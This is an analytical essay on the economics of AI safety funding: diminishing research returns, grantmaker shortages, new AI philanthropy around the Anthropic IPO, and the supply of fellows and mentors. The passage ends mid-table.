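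Researchers also duplicate one another's work. As Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a second team doing the same research adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's idea. A second identical factory, by contrast, doubles the output of goods. Extra money can also raise salaries instead of adding people.

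In a small field, each new researcher may add more than the one before. A year spent building software to examine a model's internals is more useful if a thousand people use the software than if ten do. A larger field also lets people specialise and frees some of them to check published results. Different kinds of work also depend on each other. For example, a proposal for an AI law achieves little until somebody drafts the bill and persuades legislators to pass it.

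How much a field gains from another researcher depends heavily on who joins. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. From the answers, they inferred how productive each professor expected to be. By this estimate, a professor at the 90th percentile of a major field is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. They treat this ratio as an upper bound, and it relies on researchers' beliefs about themselves. But if the true ratio is even a fifth of that, one excellent recruit to a little-known field could contribute more than several average members.

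### Chips, crops and cancer

The best-known evidence of falling returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones (who also modelled spending on AI risk) and colleagues. The paper compares the growth of an output with the number of researchers working on it, estimating that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. American crop yields grew fairly steadily between 1969 and 2009, while research on corn and soybean seeds increased more than twentyfold. In cancer medicine, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but a little over one year in 2006.

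The chip result is less discouraging if we count transistors instead of percentage growth. Density rose more than a millionfold over the period, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than a researcher did in 1971. Economists care about percentage growth because living standards depend on it. AI safety has no output that can keep doubling for decades. Its goal is to remove a risk, and it can remove each part of that risk only once, so cancer research is a closer comparison than chip research.

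Other economists dispute the general finding. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research were rising. Firms' growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, had declined. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists further objections, including faulty measurement, and notes criticisms of them. Patents are an awkward measure because changes in the law affect the number of filings. Still, the disagreement is relevant to AI safety, where papers per researcher could hold steady while each paper lowered the risk by less.

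### The knowledge production function

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Jones introduced in 1995:

*growth rate of A = θ × I<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>*

Here *A* is the level of knowledge or technology, *I* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how well people can work in parallel. At *λ* = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and at *λ* = 0 extra researchers add nothing. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how much harder further progress becomes as knowledge accumulates.

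Estimates of *λ* vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Studies that measured research effort by labour tended to give higher values. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from about 0.1 to 0.85, most below 0.5. One calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75.

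| | *λ* = 0.2 | *λ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in yearly progress from twice as many researchers | 15% | 68% |
| Gain in yearly progress from five times as many | 38% | 234% |
| Contribution of the next researcher, compared with the average | 20% | 75% |

Gan assumed a square root in his model of compute for safety, which corresponds to *λ* = 0.5, so doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 41%. A value as low as 0.2 can't hold over every range, since it would mean that 1,000 researchers make progress only four times as fast as one. It could still describe the effect of adding researchers in a country that already has 100,000.

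Allocating existing resources better might raise output more than doubling the number of researchers would. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that redistributing American professors' existing money and time could raise scientific output by about 160%. This is an upper bound, and it assumes that someone can identify the most productive researchers.

The ratio *λ*/*β* determines how much a permanent increase in the number of researchers achieves in the long run. Bloom and colleagues estimated *β* at 3.1 for the American economy, assuming no duplication (*λ* = 1), which makes the ratio about 0.32. If the country doubled its researchers and then kept their number constant, technology would at first improve twice as fast. But later problems would be harder, so the level of technology would end up only about 25% higher than without the doubling.

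Software research has had much higher returns. In the published estimates that Tadepalli compares, the central values of this ratio range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. Doubling the total research effort therefore multiplied software efficiency, the results obtained from a given amount of computing, by between 1.8 and 3.7. AI safety researchers use many of the same methods as the researchers who made these gains. But the software researchers also had growing amounts of computing power for their experiments, and estimates that count only researchers include the effects of that computing power in the researchers' contribution.

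### What a deadline changes

If dangerous AI arrives on a particular date, safety researchers need results by then. With a constant number of researchers and *T* years left, the equation gives:

*A<sup>β</sup> at the deadline = A<sup>β</sup> today + β × θ × I<sup>λ</sup> × T*

Researchers and time affect the result only through *I<sup>λ</sup>* × *T*, so doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as multiplying the remaining time by 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, whatever the value of *β*. If five years remain, doubling the field is equivalent to adding about nine months at *λ* = 0.2 and nearly three and a half years at *λ* = 0.75. Someone who accepts the lower value should prefer a one-year delay in AI development to a field twice as large, if the two are equally easy to achieve.

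Under the same formula, a field achieves more by hiring early. A thousand people working for five years put in as many working years as 5,000 people working for one year, but the larger group would achieve 28% as much at *λ* = 0.2 and 67% as much at *λ* = 0.75.

Trammell thinks even the usual equation overestimates how fast very large teams can make progress, because it allows arbitrarily fast progress if enough people join. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they have to design changes, test them and try again. He adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. This limit rises as people find better ways to divide and combine their work.

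AI safety research also has steps of this kind, since researchers can't test a safeguard on the next generation of models until a company has trained one. But Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than limits on how much work can be done in parallel. The field has only about 600 technical researchers, divided among several approaches, so it is unlikely to have reached its limit, although individual topics may have. Trammell also says that hardly anyone has studied where such limits lie.

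### Why nobody has measured the curve for AI safety

Fitting the equation to AI safety would require historical data on research effort and results. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why the data on effort is particularly hard to find for a new field. A narrow count of researchers starts near zero and grows much faster than a broad count, which starts higher.

Suppose some measure of safety doubled while the number of dedicated researchers quadrupled, but the total including relevant academics grew by only 50%. Counting only dedicated researchers would give a ratio *λ*/*β* of 0.5, close to the disappointing result for the whole economy. Including the academics would give 1.7, nearly as high as the result for language models. Leech's argument that academics contribute about as much as the dedicated field therefore affects the apparent returns to research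 as well as the field's apparent size.

Even long records may not be enough to measure how fast returns fall. Erdil and colleagues found that the equation often didn't fit the data significantly better with a measure of research effort than it did when they assumed effort had no effect. Progress is uneven, and effort usually grows so smoothly that the data can't separate its effect from the passage of time, so this result doesn't mean that research is useless.

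Results are even harder to measure in AI safety, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe and a safeguard that works today may fail on a more capable model. The strongest reasons to think returns have not yet fallen much are that the field is small and new, but neither fact shows how much the next researcher would add.

### What funders say about their last grants

Funders can see which projects they would support with a little more money. In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* described fictionalised versions of applications that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. The fund's managers expected extra donations to pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. When they decided in 2026 to close the fund, they expected to spend its remaining money, about $3.7 million, without significantly lowering their standards, according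 to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

Larger sums appear to bring diminishing returns in some areas. A 2024 post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, considered what another $10 million could do. It judged that adding fellows to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, probably brought diminishing returns but was still a reasonable use of money. In May 2026, a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some groups could do good with more money, but not enough good per dollar to meet Coefficient's current standard.

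These remarks are consistent with returns that fall gradually and remain positive. They don't show how steeply returns fall, because $10 million is only about 1% of this year's philanthropic funding, and almost any smooth curve looks flat over such a small range.

Meanwhile, returns may have risen at every field size. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, partly because more capable AI gives safety researchers better tools and partly because more qualified people want to do the work. The foundation published this to attract donors, so it had a reason to sound optimistic. But it also admitted that it had been slow to act on the rising returns to technical safety work, and it had no obvious reason to invent that mistake.

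Coefficient Giving also says it can typically direct other donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants its main funder, Good Ventures, makes. Some of these grants suit only other donors. For example, a conservative policy group may be more persuasive if its backers are conservative. At any given time, the value of an additional dollar to the field can therefore depend on who gives it.

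### Safety work that does harm

All of these estimates assume that an extra researcher at worst achieves nothing. Some safety work may increase the risk by helping companies build powerful AI sooner. The usual example is training models on people's ratings, which began inside the field but also made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people. Its defenders can reply that it made models easier to control and that companies would soon have found it anyway. Nobody knows how much sooner commercial chatbots arrived because of it.

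If dangerous AI arrives a day earlier, everyone in the field loses a day of work. In a field of 1,400 people, ignoring duplication, one person does as much work in a year as the whole field does in about six hours. By this rough measure, a researcher does net harm if a year of their work brings dangerous AI forward by more than about six hours.

80,000 Hours guesses that companies employ fewer than 10,000 researchers on frontier AI. If 10,000 researchers account for all AI progress, each brings AI forward by less than an hour a year on average. If *λ* is equal in both fields, duplication would reduce this figure and the six hours in the same proportion. A safety researcher would therefore have to speed up AI about seven times as much as a typical frontier researcher to do net harm.

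Ordinary side effects are unlikely to be that large, but a rare breakthrough could be. A safety technique that made dangerous AI arrive three months earlier would deprive the field of 350 person-years of work. The calculation leaves out the time governments would lose and the better tools faster progress would give safety researchers. It may understate the harm if AI progress feeds on itself, as it does in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, because a small advance could then lead to further ones.

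Funding can also backfire. In 2017 Coefficient Giving granted OpenAI $30 million, hoping to improve its approach to safety. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". OpenAI went on to lead the race to build more capable models, but it later raised far more from investors, so the grant may have made little difference to its growth.

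Safety research can also make dangerous products look safe. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher safety score and present it as progress on safety. The higher score may reflect a real improvement, such as fewer factual errors, but an improvement that would have come from a larger model anyway isn't a return on safety research. The study proposed that safety research pursue goals that experiments can separate from general ability.

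Tests of dangerous abilities avoid part of this problem, because a high score is a warning rather than an achievement. According to Coefficient Giving, by October 2025 evaluators were using two tests it had funded, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology, to check models before release. But if a test misses a dangerous ability, a company can still use the low score to justify a release.

Harmful projects can matter more to a funder than diminishing returns. If nineteen of twenty grants each do one unit of good and the twentieth does ten units of harm, the net benefit is nine units. Doubling the budget would raise that to eighteen at best, while identifying and refusing the harmful grant would raise it to nineteen.

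## How quickly new money can be turned into useful work

The value of a donation depends on how much extra work it buys. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money or people it can put to good use within a given time. Money beyond that amount goes unspent, raises salaries or pays for weaker projects, even if the field is far smaller than a well-run society would choose.

Most donations to AI safety go through the same stages. A donor gives money to a foundation or fund, where a grantmaker finds and judges projects and recommends an organisation to support. The organisation then hires people, who produce something useful months or years later. Speeding up one stage achieves little if the money is then delayed at the next.

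### Projected, pledged and spent

The best-known figure for new AI philanthropy is a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, who told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that new US giving from AI wealth might come to about $40 billion a year. The figure covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare. It depends on Anthropic and OpenAI both going public and on the new donors spending 10% of their assets each year.

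In a July 2026 debate, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put those assets at perhaps $400 billion and called both inputs highly uncertain. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that wealthy people in earlier booms gave about 1 to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At that rate, $400 billion in assets would produce $4 billion to $6 billion in donations a year. If AI safety received a twentieth of the donations, it would gain $200 million to $300 million a year. On Berger's assumption, the same share would be $2 billion a year, which would triple the field's present funding. Reich added that donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have a reason to spend much faster than earlier donors did.

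Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares are worth $112 billion at that price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Three weeks earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued the pledge about $32 billion lower. The company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a fund it owns, and it matches shares that its employees pledge to charity.

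The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025% of that amount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its giving has since risen sharply, with $1 billion in grants approved over the past eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

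| Money, for all causes unless marked | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New US giving from AI wealth | about $40 billion a year | Projection |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Revocable pledge |
| Anthropic's own fund | $70 billion at $83 a share | Shares transferred, no timetable for grants |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | about $66 billion at $83 a share | Pledged or promised, mostly unavailable until spring |
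| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | Approved, with several hundred million paid |
| Coefficient Giving, AI only | about $1 billion | Planned for 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI only | over $400 million | Given in 2025 |

Much of this money will go to other causes. In October, for example, the OpenAI Foundation announced that it was giving $50 million to 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

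Coefficient's budget matters most to AI safety this year. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from the foundation's main funder in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also puts the figure for AI safety at over $1 billion. If none of that money is for pandemics or other dangers, total philanthropic funding for AI safety this year is closer to $1.6 billion than $1 billion.

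### Delays before a donation reaches a funder

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Suppose an employee must wait the full 180 days after the listing, until 17 May 2027, and then donates at once. If a funder takes six weeks to approve a grant and the organisation takes three to six months to hire a researcher, the researcher starts work between late September and late December 2027, about a year after the listing.

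Donors often hesitate, and many use donor-advised funds, which give them the tax deduction immediately and let them choose charities later. Reich complained that these funds have no minimum yearly payout and that the firms running them earn fees on money that stays in the funds. Berger replied that they pay out around 20% a year on average, compared with about 5% for a typical private foundation. Without investment gains, half the money would leave an account in about three years at 20% and in more than thirteen at 5%. Reich pointed out that the average doesn't show how long any particular account sits untouched.

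A donation loses only part of its value if it is spent a year late. 80,000 Hours guesses that donors had spent a total of less than $5 billion on AI safety by mid-2026. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar spent after other donors have added another $1 billion is worth about a sixth less, and investment gains might make up part of that loss. But if dangerous AI is only a few years away, starting late can make a whole research project useless.

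### Whether there are too few grantmakers

Julian Hazell made AI policy grants at Coefficient for two and a half years before moving to another funder. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised it to perhaps 70 to 90.

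Dividing the field's philanthropic funding by his narrower count gives a rough idea of the workload. The first row uses the $566 million that funders gave in 2025, although his count dates from March 2026.

| Yearly funding | Per grantmaker if there are 60 | Per grantmaker if there are 30 | Grantmakers needed to keep the 2025 workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| $566 million | $9 million | $19 million | 30 to 60 |
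| $1 billion | $17 million | $33 million | 53 to 106 |
| $1.6 billion | $27 million | $53 million | 85 to 170 |
| $5 billion | $83 million | $167 million | 265 to 530 |

A high figure doesn't prove a shortage, because renewing a large grant to a proven organisation may take little time. Hazell's better evidence is that he regularly saw proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them, even though they were probably good enough to fund. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also makes grants, says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts, because it has little capacity to evaluate applicants. Delay can also prevent a project from being funded at all. A Coefficient grantmaker told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation and had other job offers. She thought the grant would probably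 not have happened if the foundation had been slower.

80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money "might take years to deploy" for this reason. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and most of the people quoted about the shortage are grantmakers, who may overrate the importance of their own work. But 80,000 Hours says it has heard the same from other major funders.

Muehlhauser claims that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without the hire, he says, that money would usually go unspent for another year. This can only be true of the first few hires. At that rate, ten hires would direct between $300 million and $1 billion, and the upper figure is the foundation's entire AI budget.

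Readers of his post doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch divided about 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people each, and he thought a grantmaker could easily handle more. Many of those people work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that it would be better to count everyone who could work on AI safety if somebody paid them. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and argued that if money is plentiful and good projects are rare, some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

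Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back the foundation's giving. Yet when his team looked for grants it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" ones it found. Coefficient has since reported many more opportunities, so his remark may be out of date. But Muehlhauser also wrote in May 2026 that many critical gaps had attracted no good applications.

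Coefficient has responded by deciding what the field lacks, designing a project to provide it and recruiting a founder. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and the foundation closed an open call for AI policy proposals partly to free up time for it. Grantmakers are therefore in short supply partly because projects are, since grantmakers now spend time creating projects themselves. Another reader, Aaron Scher, thought the case for hiring more grantmakers depended mainly on whether this approach works, and said the evidence he had seen was too weak to be confident that it does. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, but a comparison of recruited founders' results with those of ordinary applicants would be more convincing.

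Coefficient could also relax its standards. It told unsuccessful applicants for these jobs that more than 1,500 people had applied, yet Muehlhauser says it routinely hires fewer people than it planned because too few candidates are good enough. Several readers asked why hiring a slightly weaker grantmaker would be worse than leaving millions of dollars idle. He answered that managers' time is also scarce. The danger of harmful grants is a stronger reason for high standards, but it justifies close checks only on large or risky grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. Hazell thinks funders in general now investigate grants less rigorously than they did a year ago.

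### A $160 million grant to one organisation

One way to spend more money with few grantmakers is to make much larger grants. In July 2026 Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that researchers had founded the month before. Berger called it the foundation's biggest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires (2026). The grant equals 28% of all philanthropic funding for the field in 2025. At that year's average workload, 8 to 17 grantmakers would have needed a full year to give away as much. Resolution says that confirmation of the grant came six weeks after the first conversation.

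The terms of the grant show that Coefficient expected hiring to cause the next delay. Resolution gets $108 million regardless, while the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. If Resolution can't find enough good researchers, Coefficient can spend the rest elsewhere, so the $160 million total doesn't yet show how much Resolution has put to use.

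If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, the guaranteed money would pay for 72 people for three years, about an eighth of McAleese's count of technical safety staff. The real number is probably lower, because Resolution plans to pay well above nonprofit rates and to spend heavily on computing. Recruits from AI companies' capabilities teams or university mathematics departments would enlarge the field, but those from other safety groups would not until their old groups had replaced them.

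The grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund research elsewhere, so people who know the subject do some of the grantmaking. Concentrating so much money in one place is also risky because a mistaken research strategy would waste more of it. Resolution hopes to reduce this risk by pursuing several approaches, any one of which might succeed, and by automating part of the research. After five months, it is much easier to judge how quickly Resolution raised money than to judge the research that money will fund.

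### When research money raises pay

An organisation can spend its whole grant and still add few people to the field. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared US federal research spending with survey data on scientists' and engineers' pay. Most research money goes on salaries, and training more scientists takes years, so when the government spent more, a significant part of the increase went into higher pay for people already doing research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves might be 30 to 50% too high.

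A simple model shows how this could work in AI safety. Let *e* be the percentage by which the number of suitable people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. If the whole budget goes on salaries, then:

*staff = constant × budget<sup>e/(1 + e)</sup>*

At *e* = 1, doubling the budget adds 41% to the staff and 41% to everyone's pay. At *e* = 3, it adds 68% to the staff and 19% to pay. Duplicated research reduces the benefit further. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, 41% more staff speed it up by 19%.

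The US government funds so much research that it can affect scientists' wages nationwide. AI safety nonprofits hire only a small share of machine-learning engineers, and AI companies set the pay, so donations are unlikely to raise engineers' wages much. Experienced safety researchers are far fewer, and funders competing for them could spend a great deal just to move the same people between employers. Higher pay is still useful if it keeps a good researcher from leaving for a capabilities team. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and low public salaries may be one reason.

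Medical research shows the risk of funding that grows fast and then stops growing. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities built laboratories and hired researchers, who then needed grants of their own. Researchers kept applying after the budget stopped growing, and the share of applications that NIH funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

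The NIH budget doubled over five years, growing about 15% a year. AI safety philanthropy has grown by more than 75% in one year, and the field has no comparable network of universities and expert reviewers to handle the money. But NIH did manage to spend its larger budget, and much of the trouble came after the growth ended. So the comparison is weak evidence that AI safety can't use its new money. It is better evidence that funders should promise support for several years before they encourage people to change careers, though donors whose wealth is in AI company shares would find that hard to promise.

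### Paying for more capacity

Building capacity can itself be a good use of money. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project by Stanford students that became the training programme MATS. Its first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Hazell quotes Berger as saying that MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and that it reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, but $250,000 is only about what half a year of one researcher's work costs in the earlier examples.

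Funders can grow too. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient's giving across all causes rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and was on track for $2 billion in 2026. Its technical safety team roughly tripled over about a year, while the team's yearly grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. The team judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. This is a self-assessment, but if it is right, a lack of staff had been the main limit at the lower level of spending. Hazell adds that more grantmakers would attract more money, because donors give more readily when somebody can find and check projects for them.

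A grantmaker can add more work to the field than a researcher, but only if there are suitable people left to hire. Hazell suggests imagining what one could do with $10 million to $30 million in a year. At $500,000 per person, that pays for 20 to 60 people. Even if nine tenths of them would have found funding anyway, the grantmaker adds the equivalent of two to six workers, while a researcher adds one. If no suitable people are left, the extra grants would only move workers around or raise their pay.

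A 2026 opinion article in Fortune, co-written by the head of a job-training nonprofit, argues that charities have the talent and speed to use AI wealth, and calls the opposite view an "alarming misapprehension". This is plausible for charities as a whole, since Americans gave them $617 billion in 2025 and another $40 billion would increase the total by only 6.5%. AI safety is in a different position because its funding could triple. Food banks and malaria programmes can often expand existing work, while a safety funder may first have to find someone able to start an organisation.

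Some capacity has to exist before the money arrives. According to Pollard, GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised investment to build a supply chain for phones in case donations surge. AI safety groups could prepare by training grantmakers on small budgets, as one reader of Muehlhauser's post proposed, and giving the best of them larger sums later. They could also hire managers early. Muehlhauser says Coefficient can take on only so many junior grantmakers before it needs more experienced people to supervise them.

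Money can't shorten every step. A promising graduate needs time to learn which research problems matter, and training programmes need experienced mentors, who are already scarce. Hiring before the money arrives is also risky. A safety group that hires managers in early 2027 because it expects Anthropic's founders to give generously will owe salaries even if the founders change their minds.

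## The supply of researchers and mentors

Some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants and are still hard to fill. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, usually only a small fraction of the applicants have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Many people who run AI safety organisations conclude that the field is short of people rather than money. Applicants who can't get in find this hard to believe, but the field can be short of people and still turn many away, because most of those it turns away can't yet do the jobs that are hardest to fill.

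### Which people are scarce

The field attracts plenty of young researchers but is short of grantmakers and of people who can direct the work of others: senior researchers who choose good questions and supervise juniors, research managers who keep projects moving, heads of operations who handle hiring and budgets, and policy staff who have worked in government.

Much of the evidence on technical research comes from the training programme MATS. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, and concluded that a lack of senior people to supervise juniors was a major limit on growth. His report gives impressions rather than counts. MATS asks donors for money to train researchers, so it benefits from claims of a talent shortage, although a shortage of supervisors is a weaker reason to fund a programme that mostly produces juniors.

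On policy, Teichman heard that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how regulations get made. People learn most of this by working in government. Some government jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, which shrinks the pool further. Teichman interviewed fewer policy organisations than technical ones, and hardly anyone has published data on what policy organisations need.

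The shortage of operations staff is easier to see. 80,000 Hours reports that thousands of people applied for one round of a policy fellowship at the think tank IAPS, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Training programmes add to the imbalance. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people enter the field, estimate that in 2026 about 2,000 people will train in AI safety research fellowships and 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work.

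### As many trainees as workers

There are an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows this year. The whole field has perhaps 1,400 to 2,100 workers, so it seems to be training more people than it employs.

Part of the explanation is that fellowships are short. If each lasts twelve weeks, 2,000 fellows do about as much work in a year as 460 full-time staff. Counts based on staff lists also leave out most fellows. Some people also do more than one fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine programmes and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship.

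The numbers are still hard to reconcile with most fellows finding jobs. At McAleese's growth rates, the field adds about 300 workers a year. If 1,800 different people finish fellowships in 2026 and 80% of them stay in the field, about 1,440 people will need work, nearly five times that number. Some openings will come from departing staff, and the headcounts miss some jobs, but together these would have to provide more than a thousand jobs to close the gap. More likely, many fellows will leave the field, return to their studies or take another fellowship.

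Many fellowship programmes accept under 3% of applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) covers the 2,203 people who applied for the summer of 2026. Of these, 804 reached the final stage, mentors ranked 189 as people they would consider taking, and 126 (5.7% of applicants) got offers. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022.

Low acceptance rates somewhat exaggerate how hard it is to get into a programme, because people can apply to several. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one. In practice the chances aren't independent, since applicants rejected by one programme will often look weak to others too.

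### Why organisations turn away promising juniors

A new researcher needs someone to suggest a problem, notice when an experiment can't answer the question and say when to give up. Each senior researcher can do this for only a few people before the quality of supervision drops. According to Teichman, an organisation whose senior staff have no time left will hire only people who need little supervision, even if it can afford to hire more people.

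The same shortage makes hiring mistakes more serious, because a weak recruit takes up supervision that someone else could have had. Managers therefore want strong evidence about a candidate, and they put most weight on having worked with the person or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. They give ordinary academic references very little weight, and one interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant.

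Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for about three months and then vouch for them. Some managers told Teichman that three months is too short to tell whether a fellow can work well without close supervision. They also expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work as AI takes over more of it.

Teichman found that some larger organisations had room to supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Others may be too cautious. Hiring managers have described finding 20 or more apparently qualified candidates in a single round, and some organisations would rather leave a post empty for months than risk choosing the wrong person. If an employer hires nobody even though a good second choice is available, its own standards are partly responsible for the shortage.

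### How many trainees stay in the field

The 80% retention that MATS reports is for alumni who finished before 2025. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), an earlier survey, found that 78% of the 72 alumni who responded were working on alignment or control. That figure is uncertain because only 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes responded. The true share would be 36% if none of the others worked in the field and 90% if all of them did.

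People who have left the field are less likely to answer alumni surveys. MATS (2026) warns that respondents to its 2025 alumni survey were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effects.

Clay also estimated retention at about 80% for his nine fellowships, but he calls this a rough indication. He used AI tools to extract information from LinkedIn profiles and judged by eye whether each person's job counted as AI safety. The sample leaves out people who never listed the fellowship on their profile, and a third of it comes from MATS. Retention may be lower at programmes that are shorter, remote or less well known to employers. It may also be lower for 2026 fellows, who face far more competition than the people in either sample did.

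Not everyone who stays in AI reduces the risk from it. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

For a donor, retention matters less than how many people entered the field because of the programme. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5 to 10% of participants in another training programme became safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has taught more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people 10% more likely to join, about 100 of them joined because of BlueDot. The figure of 1,000 is close to McAleese's count for the entire field in 2025, so either BlueDot has taught a very large share of the field or the figure is based on a broader definition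 of an AI safety job than his.

### The cost of bringing in a researcher

Arb Research estimated that each additional researcher from AI Safety Camp costs $12,000 to $30,000. It also estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become additional researchers, which implies spending of only about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant.

MATS is much more expensive. In autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered each fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing over ten weeks, or about $30,000 in all. Housing, meals, travel and the programme's staff cost extra. If 80% of fellows stay, that is $37,500 for each one who does. If half of those would have joined anyway, it is $75,000 for each additional researcher.

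Even $75,000 is small compared with the $500,000 a year that a researcher's work costs in the earlier examples. A field with $1 billion a year can therefore afford to train more people. But these figures leave out the mentors' time, which donors can't easily buy more of.

### How fast the number of senior staff can grow

A simple model shows how the supply of mentors limits growth. Suppose the field gets new senior staff only by training them:

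*yearly growth in senior staff = share who mentor × juniors per mentor × share who stay ÷ years to become senior*

For illustration, suppose that 30% of senior staff mentor two juniors each, a junior takes four years to become senior, and 80% of juniors stay. For every 100 senior staff, there are then 60 juniors in training. Each year 15 of them finish and 12 of those stay, so the number of senior staff grows by 12% a year. If 5% of senior staff also leave each year, growth falls to 7%, and their number takes about ten years to double instead of six.

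The formula slightly overestimates growth because it assumes that a quarter of the juniors are ready every year, even when most have just arrived. If each one needs exactly four years, 100 senior people become 148 after four years, or about 10% growth a year.

| Change to the illustrative numbers | Growth by the formula | Growth if every junior needs the full time |
|---|---|---|
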